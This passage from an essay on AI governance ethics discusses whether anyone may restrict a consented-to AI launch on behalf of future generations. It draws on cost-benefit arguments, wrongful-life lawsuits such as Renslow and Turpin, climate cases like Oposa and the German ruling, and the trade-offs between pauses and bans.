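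A better survey could ask about the ten-year wait from section 7, and would state both the lower risk of extinction and the deaths from diseases that an earlier launch might have cured. It could then replace the deaths in a failed launch with permanent sterility, as Schubert and colleagues did, to separate concern for future generations from fear for oneself. Anyone who would still wait would be giving up some of their own chance of a longer life for other people.

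## Establish who may restrict on their behalf

A woman who would wait ten years for a safer AI launch can give up her own chance of a longer life for the sake of people not yet born, but it doesn't follow that she may make her dying neighbour give up his. Even if a launch would harm future people, whoever stops it needs the authority to do so, and future people can't grant it.

### Harm and authority

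A teacher may be right that a pupil's parents are neglecting him, but she can't take him home with her. She has to report them to officials, who have to persuade a court. If she sees the father about to throw the boy out of a window, though, she may grab the father's arm without asking anyone. Stopping a launch minutes from killing everyone would be like grabbing the arm. Restricting AI for years would be more like taking custody, because there would be time to gather evidence and hear objections.

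A restriction that prevents harm to others can be justified even if everyone alive consents to the risk, but other limits still apply. Judges in many countries ask whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the gain is worth the loss. A ban is unnecessary if compulsory safety tests would reduce the risk as much. A ten-year delay that reduces the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is probably out of proportion to the lives lost because of it. The people who would lose most, especially the old and the sick, should also be able to see the evidence, challenge it and ask an independent body to review the decision.

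Consent still affects whether a restriction is proportionate. If everyone alive wants the launch, that is good evidence that a restriction would take a lot from them, so the restriction needs a stronger justification than one most people already support.

### Nobody can dismiss the guardian

Unlike voters, people not yet born can't instruct a representative or remove one who misjudges what they want, so anyone can claim to speak for them and they can't contradict the claim. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future*, an essay critical of longtermism, objects to self-appointed trustees whom nobody can hold to account because their beneficiaries don't exist yet.

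This objection mainly targets wealthy technologists who use the importance of the future to justify their own power. One of the essay's examples is OpenAI's stated mission of developing AI "for the benefit of all humanity". The objection therefore applies to people who want to launch as well as to people who want to stop them. A developer who promises better lives to billions of descendants is also speaking for people who can't reply. But in the pure case, the developer has the consent of everyone alive, and an official who stops the launch doesn't.

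Later people might also outnumber the living many times over, so a guardian who could cast one vote for each of them would win every election. The essay draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that treating a single value as supreme leads to tyranny, because it can justify any harm to people now alive. This is a good reason not to give the guardian a majority, but it doesn't show that later people should have no protection.

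Some philosophers doubt that future people have any rights for a guardian to enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Will Theory holds that people have a right only if they can exercise it, by demanding or waiving its enforcement. The entry instead assumes the Interest Theory, on which a right protects someone's interests whether or not she can claim it. One objection to the Will Theory is that infants surely have a right not to be killed, even though they can't demand anything in court.

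### Votes, trustees and constitutions

One reply to the democratic objection is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. If a town votes unanimously to dump its sewage in a river, the vote gives it no authority over the people downstream. A unanimous vote of everyone alive would have the same defect if a launch harmed people born later.

This principle is hard to turn into votes because the decision to launch also determines who will be born. Joan, for example, will exist only if developers rush the launch. A proxy who voted as she would want might well vote for the rush, since she is glad to be alive, while a proxy for the people who would be born after a delay would vote against it. A guardian can avoid this problem by defending a standard that applies to whoever is born, such as that they should be able to govern themselves.

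A trustee who manages a fund for a family's descendants already works in roughly this way. She doesn't know who they will be and doesn't have to guess their tastes, but she must preserve the fund, avoid profiting from her position and answer to a court. *What We Owe the Future* similarly concludes that the most defensible duty to later people is to avoid closing off their options. It also argues that demands for sacrifice are most credible when they come from people who share the sacrifice. A healthy 30-year-old official would probably gain from a delay, so she should be especially careful about imposing one on 85-year-olds.

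The essay mentions the commissioners that Wales and Hungary created to represent future interests. The Welsh commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes, but can't veto a decision. Hungary had a separate parliamentary commissioner for a few years, but replaced the post in 2012 with a deputy to the general ombudsman. A commissioner can make a government explain itself publicly, but living politicians appoint the commissioner and can weaken the office.

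Constitutional limits are harder to remove. Hartwig (2024) discusses green constitutionalism, the view that present generations must not make choices that jeopardise later generations' ability to meet their own needs. Voters could adopt such a limit on AI while most of them wanted it, and it would still bind a later majority that had changed its mind. Like constitutional protections for minorities, the limit would have a democratic origin even when it blocked what that majority wanted.

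But a unanimous population could usually amend its constitution, and a court order has no effect unless somebody carries it out. If everyone in the pure case wanted the launch to go ahead regardless of its effect on later people, nobody would stop it. But the pure case doesn't require everyone to want that. A judge might gladly accept the risk for herself and still think she has no right to impose it on a child.

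### What citizens would pay for

Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments should go no further for the distant future than funding measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and any others that citizens are willing to pay for on moral grounds. They think people who care especially about the long-term future should try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more, but shouldn't urge governments to exceed this limit.

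The ordinary test already justifies a lot. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if only they are counted.

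They add what they call altruistic willingness to pay. The US Department of Justice has already considered this in a rule on access to buildings, where it looked at what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to let wheelchair users in. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

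A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would go much further. It might regulate new technology so cautiously that living people missed out on cures. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. They also think there is a moral reason to respect fellow citizens' preferences. If people who care about the distant future are suspected of being willing to sacrifice the present for it, voters may exclude them from politics, which would leave both present and future generations worse off.

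This argument works best when measures that protect the living also protect their descendants. Hardly anyone expects to gain from a pandemic, but in the pure case people want the launch because they expect to gain enormously from it. In section 7's illustration with a constant death rate, the average living person loses 183 expected years of life by waiting ten years. At $100,000 per year of life, a figure Shulman and Thornley use in one calculation, and a discount rate of 3%, the loss is worth about $320,000 per person. Few people would give up that much for strangers in the distant future, so Shulman and Thornley's rule would favour launching at once. With more realistic death rates, the same calculation favours waiting even for the sake of the living.

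Their limit also treats protecting later people as generosity, which makes sense for building a refuge but little sense for deciding whether to harm them. A government deciding whether a factory may poison a river that flows into another country shouldn't ask how much its citizens would pay to keep foreigners healthy. Likewise, if a launch would harm a child born next year, her protection shouldn't depend on how much people alive today would pay for it. The limit is more plausible for people who would never exist as a result, since it is doubtful that they have any complaint. Shulman and Thornley may still be right that no elected government could maintain a restriction that nearly all its citizens opposed.

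### The unborn in court

In 1965, an Illinois hospital twice gave a thirteen-year-old girl the wrong type of blood. According to her lawsuit, she found out only in 1973, when she was pregnant. Her daughter Leah was born early, needed a complete exchange of her blood and allegedly suffered permanent brain damage. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), the Supreme Court of Illinois allowed Leah to sue, although the hospital made its mistake before she was conceived. According to the lead opinion, the hospital would have been liable if the girl had already been pregnant without its knowledge, so it made no sense to excuse the hospital because she conceived later.

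The case resembles Feinberg's buried poison, but it may not help much in the pure case, where every parent accepts the risk of a launch. The lead opinion based the duty to Leah on a breach of duty to her mother. Developers may have breached no duty to parents who accepted the risk, and a court would then have to recognise a separate duty to the child. The hospital warned that a nuclear accident could damage people's genes and lead to lawsuits by generation after generation. The judges answered that Leah was not a remote descendant and left such claims for later cases.

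They also assumed that Leah would have existed without the transfusions. Parfit might have doubted this, because two transfusions nearly eight years before her conception could easily have changed which child her mother had.

Courts usually reject a child's claim, known as a wrongful life suit, when she would plainly not have existed otherwise. Ten years after *Renslow*, the same court heard *Siemieniec v. Lutheran General Hospital*, which Open Casebook's *Wrongful Birth, Wrongful Life, the Non-Identity Problem* reprints. A pregnant woman asked about the risk of haemophilia, and doctors told her that her chance of carrying the classic form was very low. Her son Adam was born with another form, and she said she would have had an abortion if she had known the risk. The judges rejected Adam's claim because proper care would not have given him a healthy life, and they distinguished his case from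 Leah's on this ground.

The court has kept the child's claim separate from the parents'. DeGrand explains in *Quick take on the Illinois Supreme Court's Clark v. Children's Memorial Hospital* that, to preserve this distinction, the court later refused to let parents recover the extraordinary costs of caring for a disabled child after he grows up.

The Supreme Court of California reached a compromise in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). A specialist had wrongly told a couple that their daughter could hear, and they then conceived Joy, who inherited the same deafness. The court refused to compensate Joy for being born deaf because it saw no rational way to compare her life with never existing. It did let her recover the cost of special teaching and equipment, reasoning that the pleasures of her life might offset her suffering but not those expenses. Justice Mosk dissented because he thought it inconsistent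 to allow one kind of damages and refuse the other. The compromise would be hard to extend to Joan, whose complaint is not about money.

In 2006, Australia's High Court rejected two wrongful life claims by six votes to one, according to *Wrongful life claims*. In *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, Stretton (2006) argues that the judges were wrong to treat existence and non-existence as impossible to compare.

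Other lawsuits ask a government to change its policy rather than pay for an injury. In *Oposa vs. Factoran*, a case decided by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, children sued to cancel timber licences and said they also represented "generations yet unborn". The judges had "no difficulty" in allowing this, according to a passage quoted in University College Cork's case law database. They let the lawsuit proceed but did not cancel the licences themselves.

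According to ESCR-Net's *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al*, the judges reasoned that by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also performing their duty to protect that right for later generations. So the case could have gone ahead without the children representing the unborn. Representing the unborn may even put them at risk, because a failed class action can bind everyone in the class.

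The German climate ruling came closer to recognising a duty to future people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the judges found the law incompatible with fundamental rights because it did not specify enough emission reductions after 2030. They rejected the other complaints. Bodle (2021) adds that they found no breach of the state's duty to protect people up to 2030, and left open whether there is a right to a humane future.

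Winter describes the claimants as children and adults, most living in Germany and some in Bangladesh and Nepal. Those in Germany succeeded because too much delay before 2030 would force drastic cuts afterwards, which would restrict their own freedom. According to the headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the constitution can also create an "objective duty to protect future generations". Such a duty binds the state without giving any individual a right to enforce it.

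In *California v. BP*, Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies to make them pay for sea walls and other defences. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2018, partly because the cities had not shown that the sea would have stopped rising if any one company had produced less. An appeals court vacated the dismissal in 2020, so the decision is a weak precedent. Nedevska (2019), in *The non-identity problem in climate ethics*, points out that the cities' difficulty was that many companies had contributed to one harm, rather than who would be born. But she argues that the non-identity problem could defeat a claim about distant people in a similar way, because the usual idea of harm doesn't apply there either.

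A lawsuit over an AI launch might face both obstacles. A single company could cause the whole disaster, which would make causation easier to show than in the oil case. But the company could argue that a rival would have launched a month later anyway, and that later victims owe their existence to the launch.

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations with their Pact for the Future. They promised to safeguard the needs and interests of later generations, but the declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody a right to sue.

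All these cases relied on living claimants. Leah, Adam and Joy were alive when they sued, the Philippine and German claimants included children, and the American cities were protecting land and people already there. A lawsuit against a launch would therefore be easiest to bring in the name of a living child, who has not accepted the risk. It would have to succeed before the launch, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

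### Pauses and bans

A guardian who is supposed to keep future generations' options open should also be careful about how she restricts people alive today. A time-limited pause ends on a fixed date, a conditional ban ends when developers meet a stated safety standard, and a permanent ban has no planned end.

| Restriction | What later people could still decide | Main danger to them |
|---|---|---|
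| Ten-year pause | Whether to launch, with ten more years of research | The pause may end before the technology is safe enough |
| Conditional ban | Whether to launch once the standard is met | The standard may be impossible to meet, or officials may keep raising it |
| Permanent ban | Whether to repeal the ban | They may lose cures because of a decision they had no part in |

A failed launch could close off all these choices, whereas people can still launch after a pause. A ten-year pause would also let about 1.3 billion people now aged eight to seventeen reach adulthood before the decision. New infants still couldn't take part, but the people with the longest lives at stake would have more of a say.

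In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a prohibition now rather than after another warning. An immediate prohibition need not be permanent. When governments impose it, they could say what evidence would lead them to lift it.

A permanent ban is harder to justify on behalf of later people, because they might want the technology. Later governments could in principle repeal the ban, but a treaty or constitutional clause might be hard to undo, and the necessary skills and factories might have disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people now alive exercise power over later generations by making inherited projects hard to abandon, and a ban could do the same.

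A conditional ban fits the harm principle best, because it lasts only as long as the danger that justifies it. But its drafters would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, and requiring proof of zero risk would in practice make the ban permanent. As a safeguard, the ban could expire every few years unless an elected body renewed it. Officials would then have to keep showing that the danger was serious and that no milder rule would work. The drawback is that an impatient majority could let the ban lapse.

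### Energy, debt and birth rates

A court could require adequate protection for future people from AI risk without choosing the technical rules itself. This limit is one response to the concern that if harm to future people can justify overriding a majority on AI, it might justify overriding majorities on almost everything. Energy policy is the closest comparison, since emissions and nuclear waste can kill people who never agreed to the risk. The German judges overrode an elected legislature to some extent by requiring it to plan further emissions cuts, but they left most of the means to politicians.

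Public debt is a weaker case. Tofall (2021), in *Freedom rights of future generations*, argues that the German ruling's reasoning applies beyond climate protection, because it limits how far one generation may postpone problems and shift the burden to others. But later citizens inherit government bonds as well as the debt, and some of the borrowed money may have built railways they use. They can also raise taxes, cut spending or renegotiate the debt. Public debt might therefore justify a borrowing limit that voters adopt in advance, but not a guardian who can strike down any budget she considers selfish.

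Birth rates are the hardest test for restrictions made on behalf of future generations. If a restriction on AI is justified by the interests of infants and of later people who will actually exist, it doesn't imply a duty to have children. But concern for actual people could also be used to justify limits on births, for example if overcrowding would leave later children without food. Mill accepted laws forbidding couples to marry if they couldn't support a family. China's one-child policy went much further, and officials sometimes enforced it through compulsory abortions and sterilisations.

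Even if too many births would harm later people, that would not justify controlling births by methods that violate people's bodies. Banning the launch of an AI system involves no such violation, so someone can support restricting AI without supporting control over who has children. The reasoning for restricting AI would also allow a government to stop a laboratory from releasing an engineered virus that might leave future generations blind, even if everyone alive was willing to take the risk.
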